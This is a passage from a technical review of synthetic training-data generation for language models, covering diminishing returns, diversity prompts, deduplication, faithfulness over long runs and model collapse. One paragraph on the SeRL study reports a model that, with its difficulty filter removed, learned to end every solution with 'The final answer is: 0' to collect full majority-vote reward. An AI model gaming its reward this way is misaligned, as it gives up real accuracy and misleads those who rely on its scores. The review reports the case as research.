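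Guo and colleagues assume that the density of items near zero follows a power law, *cq*^(α − 1), where *c* and α are positive constants. For large *r*, (1 − *q*)^*r* is close to *e*^(−*rq*), and the gap becomes

∫ *e*^(−*rq*) *cq*^(α − 1) d*q* = *c*Γ(α) *r*^(−α) = *Ar*^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which is just a number once α is fixed. If α is 0.5, halving the gap takes four times as many examples. A run that needed 1,000 examples to get within 10 percentage points of its ceiling would need 4,000 to get within 5 points and 16,000 to get within 2.5.

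The ceiling depends on which items have *q* = 0, because no number of draws will produce them. A new document or a different generator can give some of these items a positive probability, so expanding the source can raise the ceiling when more draws can't. A different prompt could also do this, at least in principle. Guo and colleagues treat the ceiling as a property of the source, but their definition of *q* also depends on the prompt and the filter.

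The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that seeing an item once is enough for the student to benefit from it, although students often benefit from seeing the same fact in several forms. It also assumes that the benefits of different items add up, and that the draws are independent, which they aren't if the prompt includes earlier examples. Finally, it doesn't allow for harmful examples, so its curve can flatten but never fall.

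### More answers or more questions

To test the model, Guo and colleagues fixed a pool of exam questions and varied only how many answers the generator wrote for each. Fixed-source synthesis here means writing more answers to the same questions, and the "items" in the model are skills or patterns of reasoning instead of facts in a text.

The training questions, 1,833 in mathematics and 2,010 in physics, came from SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions. The team generated answers with DeepSeek-V3.1 and the weaker Qwen2.5-72B using *rejection sampling*, generating several answers and keeping only those that pass a check. A judge model compared each answer with the official one, and the team aimed to collect 32 correct answers per question. They then trained students on the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 answers to each question, three times for each setting. They scored each student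 by sampling eight responses to every test question and averaging the share that were correct.

A Llama-3.1-8B student trained on DeepSeek's mathematics answers scored 29.3% with one answer per question, 32.4% with four, 36.7% with 16 and 38.6% with 32. The first three extra answers added about one percentage point each, while the last 16 added about 0.12 points each. The table shows the effect of going from 16 to 32 answers for every combination of generator and student.

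| Generator and student | Mathematics, 16 answers | Mathematics, 32 answers | Physics, 16 answers | Physics, 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen2-7B | 39.8% | 42.4% | 28.5% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7% | 38.6% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen2-7B | 32.9% | 33.8% | 25.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-8B | 34.1% | 34.0% | 26.9% | 26.7% |

Student models were still improving at 32 answers when the stronger generator wrote them, but had almost stopped improving when the weaker one did. The Llama student levelled off at 34% in mathematics with Qwen2.5-72B's answers but reached 38.6% with DeepSeek's, so its own capacity can't have caused the plateau.

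Some of the gains may come from longer training, since every student made eight passes over its data, whatever the size.

Guo and colleagues then fitted a curve to the results for up to 16 answers and used it to predict the result for 32. The curve was *P*(*r*) = *P*∞ − *Ar*^(−α), where *P*(*r*) is the student's accuracy with *r* answers and *P*∞ is its ceiling. Across the eight combinations of generator, student and subject, the average error was 0.45 percentage points. Assuming no change from 16 answers gave an error of 0.85 points, and extending a straight line on a logarithmic scale gave 0.54.

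This forecast is accurate, and a developer could use such a curve to help decide when to stop. But it is weak evidence that accuracy has a ceiling. The straight line, which has no ceiling, did only 0.09 points worse, and that difference is smaller than the standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.9 points across repeated training runs with 32 answers. The results clearly show diminishing returns, but it is much less certain whether, and where, accuracy would level off completely for the stronger generator.

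A more useful comparison for someone with a fixed budget is between new questions and more answers to the same ones. The team compared the full question pool with random subsets of a half and a quarter of it, keeping the total number of examples equal. At the smallest budget, this meant one answer to every question, two answers to half of them, or four answers to a quarter of them. In physics, using all the questions was best at every budget. In mathematics, the full pool only matched the quarter pool at the smallest budget but beat it at the largest, where the full pool had eight answers per question and the quarter pool had 32. The coverage model predicts this, because answers start to repeat sooner when they are drawn from fewer questions.

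The result also held on a larger and more varied source. The team used up to about 320,000 questions from several science and technology subjects, with Qwen3-4B as the student. They compared adding new questions with one answer each to generating several answers per question for fixed pools of 80,000 and 160,000 questions. Adding questions gave better results at every matched budget, and the advantage grew with the budget.

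Questions that a model wrote from existing ones were a poor substitute for new ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about four questions from each original in mathematics and physics. Student models trained on the enlarged pool did better when the number of answers per question stayed the same, but they also had about four times as many examples. When the team matched the total number of examples, adding more answers to the original questions worked better than adding the synthesized questions. Repetition may not be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek also wrote the answer key for its questions and some of those answers may have been wrong. The team tried only one way of synthesizing questions, so a better one might change the result.

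Guo and colleagues also tried to get more from the same questions by changing how the generator answered them. They lowered the sampling *temperature*, which controls how random the model's word choices are, from 1.2 to 0.6 or almost zero. They also had the generator answer as various invented people, picked the most dissimilar answers from the pool, kept wrong answers, and had the generator correct its mistakes. In mathematics, eight such variants scored between 0.99 points below and 0.35 points above plain rejection sampling, averaged over all budgets. In physics, the invented roles made the answers more varied, but the students did slightly worse.

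Some variety still helps. When DeepSeek generated the data and Llama was trained on it, lowering the temperature almost to zero reduced the best mathematics score from 38.6% to 36.3%. Moderate randomness seems to be enough for this kind of task, and adding more doesn't help.

All of these experiments used mathematics, physics and other science questions, mostly with small student models, and the main tests used at most 32 answers per question. Each question had a known answer, so errors were easy to filter out. The results may not carry over to creative requests, which have no official answer to check against, or to questions about a company's manuals, which may depend more on remembering facts than on reasoning.

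### Adding a second generator

Source expansion can also mean adding a second generator. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open models on requests with many good answers, such as asking for a simple way to remember the formula for the tangent. Each model gave 50 answers per request and was scored on the total quality of its distinct answers, as a percentage of the highest possible total.

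On the largest set of requests in this test, the best single model scored 23.8%. Splitting the 50 answers between the two best models raised this to 25.6%, but on a second set the same approach lowered the score from 47.0% to 45.6%. Choosing the best model separately for each request gave 33.0% on the first set and 59.6% on the second, but finding the best model requires running all 18 first. Liu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the best model instead. It reached 26.3% on held-out requests from the first set, so most of the potential gain has not yet been achieved.

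A second generator therefore doesn't necessarily add much new content. It helps most when it is good at the requests where the first one repeats itself. Liu and colleagues measured only the answers, so their study doesn't show how much a student would gain from them.

### Prompts that produce more variety

Changing the prompt made little difference in Guo and colleagues' work, but their generators were answering questions that people had already written. The prompt can make a large difference when the generator also has to decide what to ask. *GenQA* (Chen, Qadri and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this early on, using a handful of prompts to build a dataset of about 11 million questions.

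In the simplest test, Gemini 1.0 Pro, an old Google model, gave only 33 different colours when asked for a random colour 1,000 times. It gave 383 when asked to list 100 colours and pick the one at a position that a script had chosen at random. It gave 782 when it was also asked for 100 variants of the chosen colour, and one of those was picked at random. The random number takes much of the choice away from the model, so the results are no longer always the obvious colours.

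The same method worked for exam-style questions. Chen and colleagues prompted the model to list topics, then list subtopics, then write a question that required knowledge of one subtopic. They generated 3,000 questions with each of several prompts and measured how similar each question was to its nearest neighbour. The prompts with lists produced the least repetition, and adding a phrase such as "Be weird" reduced it a little more.

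They also report that 85% of outputs were unique with their list prompts, compared with 15% when they sent GPT-3.5 an empty prompt two million times. This second comparison is less informative because the model and the size of the run also differed.

More recent models have the same problem. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) used 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as naming a US state, and collected 100 responses per question from a range of models. On average, the models gave only 10% of the correct answers when asked for one at a time, and 64% when asked for 20 at once. Asking for a probability with each answer raised this to 67%, and continuing in the same conversation raised it to 71%. Most of the improvement came from asking for a list, because a model can avoid repeating answers that it can see. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 100% to 96%.

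One cause of the narrow output is the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a poetry test in the same study, the open model Tulu 3 had a diversity score of 45.4% before this training. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after training on example answers and to 10.8% after further training on human preferences. It stayed at around 30% when the prompt asked for several poems with probabilities. *Verbalized Sampling* attributes the narrowing to people's tendency to prefer familiar-sounding text, which means that training on their preferences pushes the model towards its most typical answers.

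The extra variety can also help the student models trained on the data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each kind of prompt, and a third model answered them. Averaged over three student models and three benchmarks, accuracy was 32.8% without training on this data. Training on questions from the simple prompt lowered it to 30.6%, while questions from the list prompt raised it to 34.3% and those from the best version of the prompt with probabilities raised it to 37.5%.

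This is compatible with Guo and colleagues' findings because their human-written questions already covered a range of topics, which left less for a better prompt to fix. In the mathematics experiment here, the generators had to produce the topics themselves.

### Choosing the target in advance

A pipeline that generates examples from documents can prompt the generator to vary its approach or specify exactly what it should write about. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) uses the first option. The generator lists different ways to study a document, such as paraphrasing it or turning it into questions, and then applies each one. This gives more variety than a single fixed method, but the generator still selects which parts of the document to use.

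Repetition seems to become a problem at large scale. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated up to 700 million tokens from 265 short stories with several methods, including Active Reading. Each method eventually gave diminishing returns on a reading test. Han and colleagues suspected that the rewritten stories differed in style but kept returning to the same topics, so they added an instruction to focus on a particular question that a model had already written about the same story.

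The rewritten stories became more varied in wording and meaning. In a mixture with question-answer pairs, the change raised the student's best score from 67.0% to 68.2%. The benefit appeared mainly once the generated text was more than 100 times as long as the source. This modest gain required no new documents, which suggests that the earlier plateau was partly due to the prompt.

Alimaskina and colleagues went further and assigned each question to a specific sentence. In tests on the documents with the HTML-like fragments, this reduced the share of questions about the fragments from 85.3% to 52.9% on the Cartridges paper, from 52.6% to 17.4% on LongHealth and from 61.8% to 17.5% on QASPER. Asking for four different questions in one call also reduced the share, but by only 10 to 21 percentage points.

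In the coverage model, assigning targets replaces random draws with a list of facts to cover. In the earlier example, 100 questions, each assigned a different fact, would cover all 100 facts if the generator followed its instructions, while 100 random draws cover 67. However, questions about single sentences may miss connections between distant parts of a document. Once every sentence has a question, the next round also has to reuse the same sentences in a different way.

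Another option is to give the generator a different real example to rewrite each time. In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), online posts that a model had rewritten to remove toxic content were slightly more diverse than the original posts and much more diverse than conversations a model had made up. The variety comes from the real posts, so each new example needs a new post. This makes the method closer to source expansion than to getting more out of a fixed source.

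### Remembering earlier examples

Few studies directly compare early and late examples from the same run. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) asked GPT-5-mini for 200 batches of five items, using the same prompt each time and giving the model no memory of earlier batches. They used embedding similarity to measure the share of items in the last 50 batches that were near-copies of items in the first 50. The share was 34% for exam questions in biology and computer science, 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging. Each figure comes from a single run. Three packaging runs averaged 5.6%.

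Later examples repeat more because there are more earlier ones to match, as the coverage model predicts. Every batch came from the same model with the same prompt, so the last batch should be as varied as the first when judged on its own. The progressive loss of diversity that Lingo and Chhajer describe therefore doesn't imply that the generator deteriorates, and restarting it wouldn't help.

Their remedy has two main parts. A filter rejects any item that is too similar to one already in the dataset. The prompt also changes with each batch, listing recent items to avoid, overused topics and categories with few items to draw from next. With both parts, the share of near-copies among later items fell to zero in all three subjects. The filter alone guarantees that result, because it removes the same items that the measure counts.

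The number of rejected items is more informative, since it shows how often the generator still repeated itself. For exam questions, the filter rejected 15.5% of items when the prompt stayed the same and 8.1% when it changed. With Claude Haiku 4.5 writing packaging ideas, the rate fell from 30.1% to 11.0%. With GPT-5-mini on the same task, it fell only from 5.7% to 5.0%. Changing the prompt therefore seems to help most where repetition is worst, although a few runs of 1,000 items can't show how long the benefit would last.

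A strict filter can also remove too much. In one test, Lingo and Chhajer trained a classifier on the exam questions that passed the filter. With the normal threshold, only 54 training examples were left after the test's other restrictions, and the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 12.7%. A looser threshold left 164 examples and raised the score to 44.9%. Some near-copies are evidently worth keeping when the alternative is a tiny dataset. Removing repeats also leaves a larger share of unusual items, and errors can build up among them.

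## Why can later examples be less faithful to the source?

Making a dataset larger doesn't by itself make the later examples less faithful. Suppose a pipeline picks a random chunk of text for each example and sends it to the same generator with the same prompt. Let *w*(*c*) be the probability of picking chunk *c*, and *p*(*c*) the probability that the generator writes a faithful example from that chunk. The probability that any given example is faithful is then

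*p* = Σ *w*(*c*) *p*(*c*)

This formula doesn't include the example's position in the run, so if the first example has a 95% chance of being faithful, the 50,000th does too. The number of unfaithful examples grows from about 50 in the first thousand to about 2,500 in the full 50,000, but their share stays at 5%. Unlike repetition, faithfulness doesn't depend on which pairs are already in the dataset.

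If later examples are less faithful, something in the pipeline must have changed during the run. Sometimes the only change is in which documents are being processed. In tests by Alimaskina and colleagues, the share of Qwen3-4B's items that were supported by the text was 24 points higher for the QASPER papers than for the Cartridges paper. A pipeline that processed the QASPER papers first would show a 24-point fall, even though the generator was working just as well. Shuffling the chunks would remove this trend.

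Other changes are harder to spot. A developer may request more examples per call or feed earlier outputs back into the pipeline. A filter may remove repeats, or the prompt may demand new questions after the source can support no more. The evidence for the effects of these changes is very uneven.

### Requesting more examples at once

Most pipelines ask for several examples per call, and the easiest way to get a bigger dataset is to ask for more. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) found that this can change the examples a lot when they generated test prompts for a chatbot that school social workers use (*A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*). In a typical prompt, a worker describes something that happened in a classroom and asks for questions to discuss with the teacher.

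The team compared two ways of instructing the generator. The simpler one gave it a two-sentence description of the setting and a few prompts that workers had written. The other gave it a *schema*, a structured template that the workers helped refine. The schema specified who writes the prompts, which people and behaviours can appear, and what each example must contain, including a first-person account of a specific observation. In an appendix experiment, the team varied the number of examples per request from 10 to 100, using two OpenAI models and two Claude models as generators and running each condition five times.

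With the simple prompt, the average length of an example roughly halved when the number requested rose from 10 to 25. At 100, each example was a single sentence or question. The output limit didn't cause this, because it rose by 350 tokens for every extra example. Adding seed examples to the prompt didn't help. With the schema, the average length stayed the same at every batch size, probably because a one-sentence example can't contain everything the schema requires.

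These results are about length, and shorter examples aren't necessarily less faithful. If anything, they score higher on the simplest measures of faithfulness. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) had a model answer 50 questions from supplied text in three styles: briefly, normally and in detail. A GPT-5.1 judge scored how well the text supported each answer. The score fell by about 0.126 points for every extra 100 tokens, because a longer answer makes more claims and so has more chances to get one wrong. If a generator's examples get shorter, they could therefore score better on faithfulness while becoming less useful.

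Short examples tend to lose context. When six social workers reviewed samples from batches of 100, they flagged 87% of the examples from the simple prompt as lacking context, compared with 40% of those from the schema. They didn't review smaller batches, so batch size may not be the reason. In a document-based dataset, missing context can make a question ambiguous. For example, "When does the pool close?" could refer to the time of day or the annual cleaning.

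Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured faithfulness directly in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, though for summaries rather than instruction pairs. Four models summarized documents of up to about 8,000 tokens, and the longer summaries were up to 30% of the document's length. The researchers split each summary into five equal parts, broke each part into factual claims, and used an entailment model to score how well the document supported each claim.

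In most of the models, the last part of a summary was the least faithful. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote long summaries of 8,000-token documents, its faithfulness score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Across eight document lengths, its last fifth scored between 3.3 and 11.8 points (on a 100-point scale) below the average of the other four. Mistral-7B had no consistent decline. Its last fifth ranged from 2.3 points above the others to 5.5 below.

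In human-written summaries of news articles, faithfulness dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, so the decline doesn't seem to be a normal feature of summaries. Yang and colleagues suggest that as the output gets longer, the model's attention shifts from the source to the text it has already written. The attention weights they measured in Llama and Mistral fit this explanation, but that is only a correlation. When Llama summarized each chunk of the document separately and then merged the results, the faithfulness gap between the last fifth of the summary and the rest shrank from 10.3 points to 2.0.

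A list of 50 question-answer pairs is also a long output, so the last pairs in a call may be less faithful than the first. This is a guess, because each pair is short and self-contained, unlike a sentence in the middle of a summary, and the models tested are small and old. Even if it is right, each call starts afresh, so the average wouldn't change as the pipeline made more calls. Llama's five scores average about 0.70, and a thousand such outputs would have the same average as the first ten. Faithfulness would decline over a run only if the developer kept asking for more pairs per call.

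Large requests can also make a generator switch methods. In *STILTS-NLI*, Shaw, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2026) used the documentation for STILTS, a toolkit for processing astronomical tables, to build a dataset of plain-English requests paired with STILTS commands. When they asked for more than 20 examples at a time, models newer than August 2025 wrote a Python script that cycled through the command's options. The script covered the options well, but the wording of the requests was repetitive and unnatural. The team switched to NotebookLM, a Google tool that works from uploaded documents, and repeatedly asked it for 100 more examples.

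The researchers noticed a few repeats in the later batches but didn't report errors by batch. Their automatic checks flagged 3,056 of the 7,270 pairs. They repaired or accepted 2,014 of these and removed the other 1,042 (14% of all pairs). Some flagged commands had failed only because they referred to files that didn't exist.

The breakdown by type of command suggests that a command's difficulty mattered much more than the number of examples. The team generated about 1,040 pairs for each of two commands and about 500 for each of the other ten. Of the two larger sets, the checks flagged 10% of the pairs in one and 60% in the other, which covered the toolkit's most flexible command.

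### Putting earlier outputs back into the prompt

The independence argument fails when later examples depend on earlier ones. Self-Instruct creates this dependence by including generated instructions in its prompts, but six of the eight example instructions in each prompt are hand-written, however large the pool gets. If the script had drawn all eight at random from a pool of 175 hand-written tasks and 50,000 generated ones, about 97% of prompts would have contained only generated examples, and a fault that became common in the pool could have spread to new tasks.

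*SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scored the output of a similar loop over three rounds. In each round, Llama-3.2-3B wrote 7,500 mathematics questions from prompts that mixed 500 human-written seed questions with questions it had generated recently. The model also trained on its questions as it went, so both the prompts and the generator changed. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, then rated the questions from 0 to 5 for clarity, usefulness and similar qualities.

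The seed questions averaged 3.7 for quality, and the three generated sets averaged 3.6, 3.5 and 3.5. Scores within each set varied by about 1.5 points, so the sets overlap almost completely. With 7,500 questions in each, a difference of 0.1 could still be more than chance, but it would be tiny. The team had also filtered out questions that were too similar, long, short, easy or hard, so these scores don't show what the unfiltered questions were like. No source text was involved, so the scores can't measure faithfulness either.

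A loop like this can go badly wrong when the model is the only check on its own answers, so the difficulty filter was essential. Because the pipeline had no official answers, it rewarded the model for giving the same answer as most of its 16 attempts at a question. The filter dropped questions on which fewer than 20% or more than 80% of the attempts agreed. When Fang and colleagues removed it, the model learned to end its solutions with "The final answer is: 0", even after working out the right answer. All its attempts then agreed, so it received the full reward. Its accuracy on a standard mathematics test was 11.6%, compared with 52.6% with the filter.

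*Zero-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) repeatedly had a model label examples and used some of them as demonstrations in its next prompts. The accuracy of these demonstrations fluctuated and sometimes fell after several rounds. Putting a model's outputs back into its prompts can therefore do harm, but the best-documented case, which used fresh human examples and strict filters, shows almost none.

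### Rewriting text that a model has already rewritten

A pipeline can also use its own output as the source for the next round. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) tested this in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*. They had small language models rephrase clinical notes from hospital records, then rephrase the results, for five rounds in total. After each round, they trained separate prediction models on the rewritten notes.

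Performance on one prediction task, whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days, stayed stable through all five rounds. Performance on the other, assigning diagnosis codes from a list of about 8,000, fell gradually, sometimes by a lot. The first task needs only a general picture of the patient's condition, while the second can depend on a single detail in a long note.

Even one rewrite loses many details. Liu and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 to compare individual claims in the original and rewritten notes. When Llama-3.1-8B rewrote whole notes, the originals supported 90% of the claims in the new versions, but the new versions kept only 59% of the original claims, and only 31% when the notes were longer than 2,000 words. Rewriting in chunks of about 150 words kept 79%, but the share of supported claims fell to 87%, partly because the model filled gaps when the relevant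 context was in another chunk.

The comparison covered only one round, so it is unknown how much of the later decline came from missing details and how much from false claims. In principle, both can build up. If each version is 97% faithful to the one before it, and later rounds never correct an error, the fifth version is only about 86% faithful to the original (0.97⁵). Checking each version only against the one before it would give 97% every time. Generating every example from the original text avoids this buildup.

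### Training the generator on its own output

The third way to reuse outputs is to train the generator on them. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-8B. The generator read a short encyclopedia passage and wrote training text based on it. A copy of the generator trained on that text and then answered questions about the passage without seeing it. In each round, the generator wrote 15 versions of the training text for each of 50 passages, then trained on the two versions that had worked best for each passage. The team then tested it on 200 other passages.

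They compared two fixed prompts. With "Rewrite", they asked for several rewordings of the passage, and with "Implications", they asked for a list of things that follow from it. The table shows how many questions the trained copies answered correctly, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

| Rounds of training | "Rewrite" | "Implications" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.3% | 20.3% |
| 1 | 46.9% | 26.3% |
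| 2 | 45.6% | 23.9% |
| 3 | 43.6% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 40.7% | 27.4% |

"Rewrite" got steadily worse, although it remained better than "Implications" throughout. "Implications" improved at first and then levelled off. Repeated training on similar outputs can't fully explain the decline, because both prompts involved it.

Cheong and colleagues found that the text from "Rewrite" became shorter over the rounds, while the text from "Implications" became longer. They suggest that long rewrites had more chances to distort a fact, so selecting the best ones favoured short, safe versions that left information out. This is plausible, but they didn't check the text for errors or omissions. The original method also trained on the passage itself. Cheong and colleagues left the passage out to isolate the effect of the generated text, and they suspect that this contributed to the decline. They also changed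 the model, the number of examples selected and the judge, so they can't tell which change was responsible.

An extreme version of this problem is *model collapse*, which Shumailov and colleagues (2024) described in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a model, generated text with it, trained the next model on that text, and continued for several generations. Rare content disappears first. If a fact appears in 1% of texts and the next model trains on a sample of 100, the chance that the sample misses the fact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the sample misses it, neither the next model nor its successors can learn the fact. Errors that a model introduces also become part of the next model's training data.

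Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, showed that errors kept growing when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but performance stayed roughly stable when the new data was added to the original data and all earlier outputs. They also proved this for a simple linear model. With replacement, the test error grows in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, the *i*-th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the pool, so its noise adds only 1/*i*² as much to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first model.

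Neither result applies to a single pass over a fixed source, because the generator's parameters don't change and each prompt contains the original text. The 50,000th example is therefore no further from the source than the first. Keeping the original data makes no difference here, because the pipeline never replaces it. Model collapse becomes relevant if a developer trains a new generator on the finished dataset and uses that generator to write the next dataset.

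### How removing repeats can concentrate errors

Faithfulness can also fall even if the generator doesn't change, because a filter may remove more good examples than bad ones. A source supports a limited number of distinct questions, so valid questions start to recur and a filter for repeats rejects them. There are many more possible errors, so an error is more likely to be new and pass the filter.

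Suppose that 5% of the items the generator writes are unfaithful, and that late in the run 90% of the faithful items repeat earlier ones. Out of 1,000 items, 950 are faithful, and the filter rejects 855 of those as repeats, leaving 95. If none of the 50 unfaithful items are repeats, the filter accepts 145 items, and about 34% of them are unfaithful.

In general, let *e* be the share of errors in the generator's output, *d* the share of valid items that the filter rejects as repeats, and *r* the share of errors that it rejects as repeats. The share of errors among the accepted items is

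*e*(1 − *r*) / [*e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *d*)]

If errors repeat as often as valid items (*r* = *d*), this equals *e*, and the filter makes no difference. The table shows the results when *e* is 5% and errors repeat less often than valid items.

| Valid items that are repeats | Errors among accepted items, if errors never repeat | Errors among accepted items, if errors repeat half as often as valid items |
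|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 7% |
| 90% | 34% | 22% |
| 99% | 84% | 73% |

The average error rate over the whole dataset would hide much of the increase in later batches. Suppose the generator writes four batches of 1,000, and the share of valid items that are repeats is 0%, 50%, 80% and 90% in turn. The filter accepts 1,710 valid items and 200 errors, so about 10% of the dataset is wrong, even though 34% of the items accepted from the last batch are wrong.

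This is a derivation, and no published experiment seems to have tested it. The 90% figure is also much higher than the rejection rates of 15.5% and 30.1% that Lingo and Chhajer found with an unchanging prompt. If 5% of all items were errors and none of those errors were rejected, these rates would raise the share of errors among the accepted items to only about 5.9% and 7.2%. Rejection rates should be higher in longer runs on a small source, though.

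The assumption that errors are new is also too strong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies errors that a model makes every time. To find them, it samples 15 more answers to each question the model got wrong and looks for cases where all 15 have the same meaning as the first. A filter would accept such an error once and then reject the copies. But this test repeats the same question, while a dataset generator usually writes new ones, so it doesn't measure how often errors would recur in practice.

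The derivation fits invented content better than mistakes about facts that the dataset already covers. Suppose the dataset contains the correct pair about the February closure of the Marlow Street baths, and the generator writes the same question with the answer "Every March." A filter that compares questions will reject the new pair as a repeat, although it would reject the correct pair instead if the wrong one had come first. The invented claim that the pool is two metres deep resembles nothing in the dataset, so it passes.

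Testing this derivation would take little extra work. A pipeline could save every generated item before removing repeats, then have a judge check a random sample of the rejected and accepted items from each part of the run. If the derivation is right, the error rate among all generated items will stay flat during the run while the rate among accepted items rises.

### Demanding new questions from a source that has run out

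Some pipelines tell the generator to avoid every question it has already asked. This reduces repetition, but the source may not support enough distinct questions. If it supports *k* and the pipeline requires *n*, with *n* larger than *k*, at least *n* − *k* questions will lack support. For the same reason, a model that has to name 60 different US states will get at least 10 wrong. In the list experiments in *Verbalized Sampling*, accuracy fell only slightly, but every question had at least as many correct answers as the list required.

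With documents, *k* is rarely so clear. The passage about the Marlow Street baths has four facts, but a generator can also write questions that combine two of them or that require working out the years between the opening and some later date. Still, a quota of 25 pairs for this passage would leave the generator little choice but to repeat questions or invent facts. Fixed quotas can be a problem for human writers too. *Bringing legal knowledge to the public by constructing a legal question bank* (2025) decided against requiring its writers to produce ten questions per paragraph, because some paragraphs naturally yield many more questions than others. However, the reason was the extra time and cost, not the risk of false questions.

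Questions that combine several facts are more likely to contain errors than simple ones because every fact has to be right. If a generator handles each fact correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all the facts in a three-fact question right only about 86% of the time. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models to find routes through a series of connected rooms. The models made their own training labels for long routes by joining their predictions for shorter ones. A model that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9% on routes through 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% averaged only 19.4%.

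The closest evidence on documents is Alimaskina and colleagues' test with the 600-cell table, where most of the creative questions had no support in the table. The test shows that a generator will often invent content when the source lacks what the prompt asks for. But the creative prompt suited the table poorly from the start, so the test doesn't show what happens when a suitable prompt gradually runs out of material.

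Studies of self-training models provide indirect evidence, because many push the generator towards harder questions each round. In *VisPlay* (2025), a model wrote questions about the same 200 images in every round, a setup similar to fixed-source synthesis. As the questions became harder, the estimated accuracy of the answers used for training fell from 72% to 61%. *AERO* (2026) found that the accuracy of the majority answer fell over five rounds of reasoning questions, ending at 35%. It also attributes the decline to harder questions.

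However, two other studies found the opposite. In *D²Evo* (2026), a model based on Qwen3-4B wrote new mathematics questions from existing ones over three rounds. The final model then answered the questions from every round. The share of questions on which its majority answer matched GPT-5.2's rose from 64.5% in the first round to 76.5% in the third, even though the questions became harder for the original model. Because the same model answered all the questions, the improvement came from the questions themselves, which may have become clearer or better suited to that model. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model labeled its own training examples, and the labels also became more accurate over three rounds while the selected examples became harder.

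So harder questions don't always have worse answers. But all of these studies changed the generator between rounds, and measured whether answers were correct, not whether a source supported them. A pipeline that keeps the same generator and runs out of material could behave quite differently.

No published study seems to plot faithfulness against the number of questions already generated from the same passage, which would be the most direct evidence. *YourBench* (2025), a tool that generates test questions from documents, has some of the necessary data. Three people checked each of 2,000 generated questions against the source and judged about 85% of them valid on average. The analysis compares generators and examines the effect of length, but this can't show whether a passage's 20th question is worse than its first.

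A good experiment would request the same number of questions from each of several passages, some short with few facts and others longer with many. Each prompt would list the earlier questions and ask for one new question. If faithfulness fell at the same point for all the passages, the growing prompt would be the likely cause. If it fell much sooner for the passages with few facts, the generator was probably running out of facts to ask about.

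## What happens to a model trained on larger and larger generated datasets?

In published results, a student's score can keep rising as it trains on more generated pairs, level off, or rise and then fall. Human ratings in Self-Instruct levelled off, rising little after about 16,000 instructions. In one study, the student did worse on a test after training on the largest dataset than it had before any training.

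Most of these curves come from side experiments with only a few dataset sizes, so the exact position of a peak or plateau is uncertain. The studies also differ in subject, generator and student model, so a plateau at 27,000 examples in one study doesn't predict where another dataset will level off.

### Scores that keep rising

In *DS²-INSTRUCT*, Xu, Samia and Liu (2026) trained Mistral-7B on sets of 1,000 to 6,000 generated examples. Its scores on all three datasets they tried kept rising as the sets grew, and had not levelled off at 6,000. In their main experiment, training on 6,000 examples per subject raised the model's average over seven benchmarks from 9.7% to 37.8%. Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, rose from 14.8% to 42.8%.

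Part of this gain probably came from learning how to present an answer. GPQA, one of the seven benchmarks, has four options per question, so guessing should score 25%. The untrained Mistral scored 8.6%, which suggests that it often gave no usable answer. After training it scored 30.2%, only about five points better than guessing. With the same method, Qwen2.5-7B rose from a much higher average of 48.9% to 55.0%. The benefit of learning to present answers should fade after the first few hundred examples, though, so it is unlikely to explain why scores were still rising between 1,000 and 6,000.

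A better explanation may be that the generator had not run out of new things to write about. The pipeline starts with 50 keywords for a subject. In each of 100 rounds, the generator adds five more basic concepts and five more advanced ones, for a total of up to 1,050 keywords. It then writes questions about each keyword at six levels, from recalling a definition to creating something new. This gives up to 6,300 different assignments, not counting keywords that the pipeline extracts from retrieved documents or questions that combine two keywords. In a dataset of 6,000 examples, almost every example could therefore have its own assignment.

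A student model can improve even as the quality of new examples declines, as long as enough of them are useful. The rising curve therefore may not mean that quality stays high as the dataset grows, as Xu and colleagues suggest. One author checked a random sample of 500 pairs, and between 91% and 97% passed each validity test. These percentages are averages for the finished dataset, so they can't show whether quality changed as it grew.

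### Scores that level off

*TableDreamer* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) generates tables and tasks about them. Its pipeline makes each task harder or more varied, then uses a judge model to find the tasks that the student model does badly. Those tasks go into the training set and become the starting point for the next round.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on examples generated by the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The first 27,000 examples raised its average score over ten benchmarks from 49.07% to 56.02%. Another 25,000 raised it only to 56.80%. The gain per thousand examples fell from about 0.26 points to 0.03.

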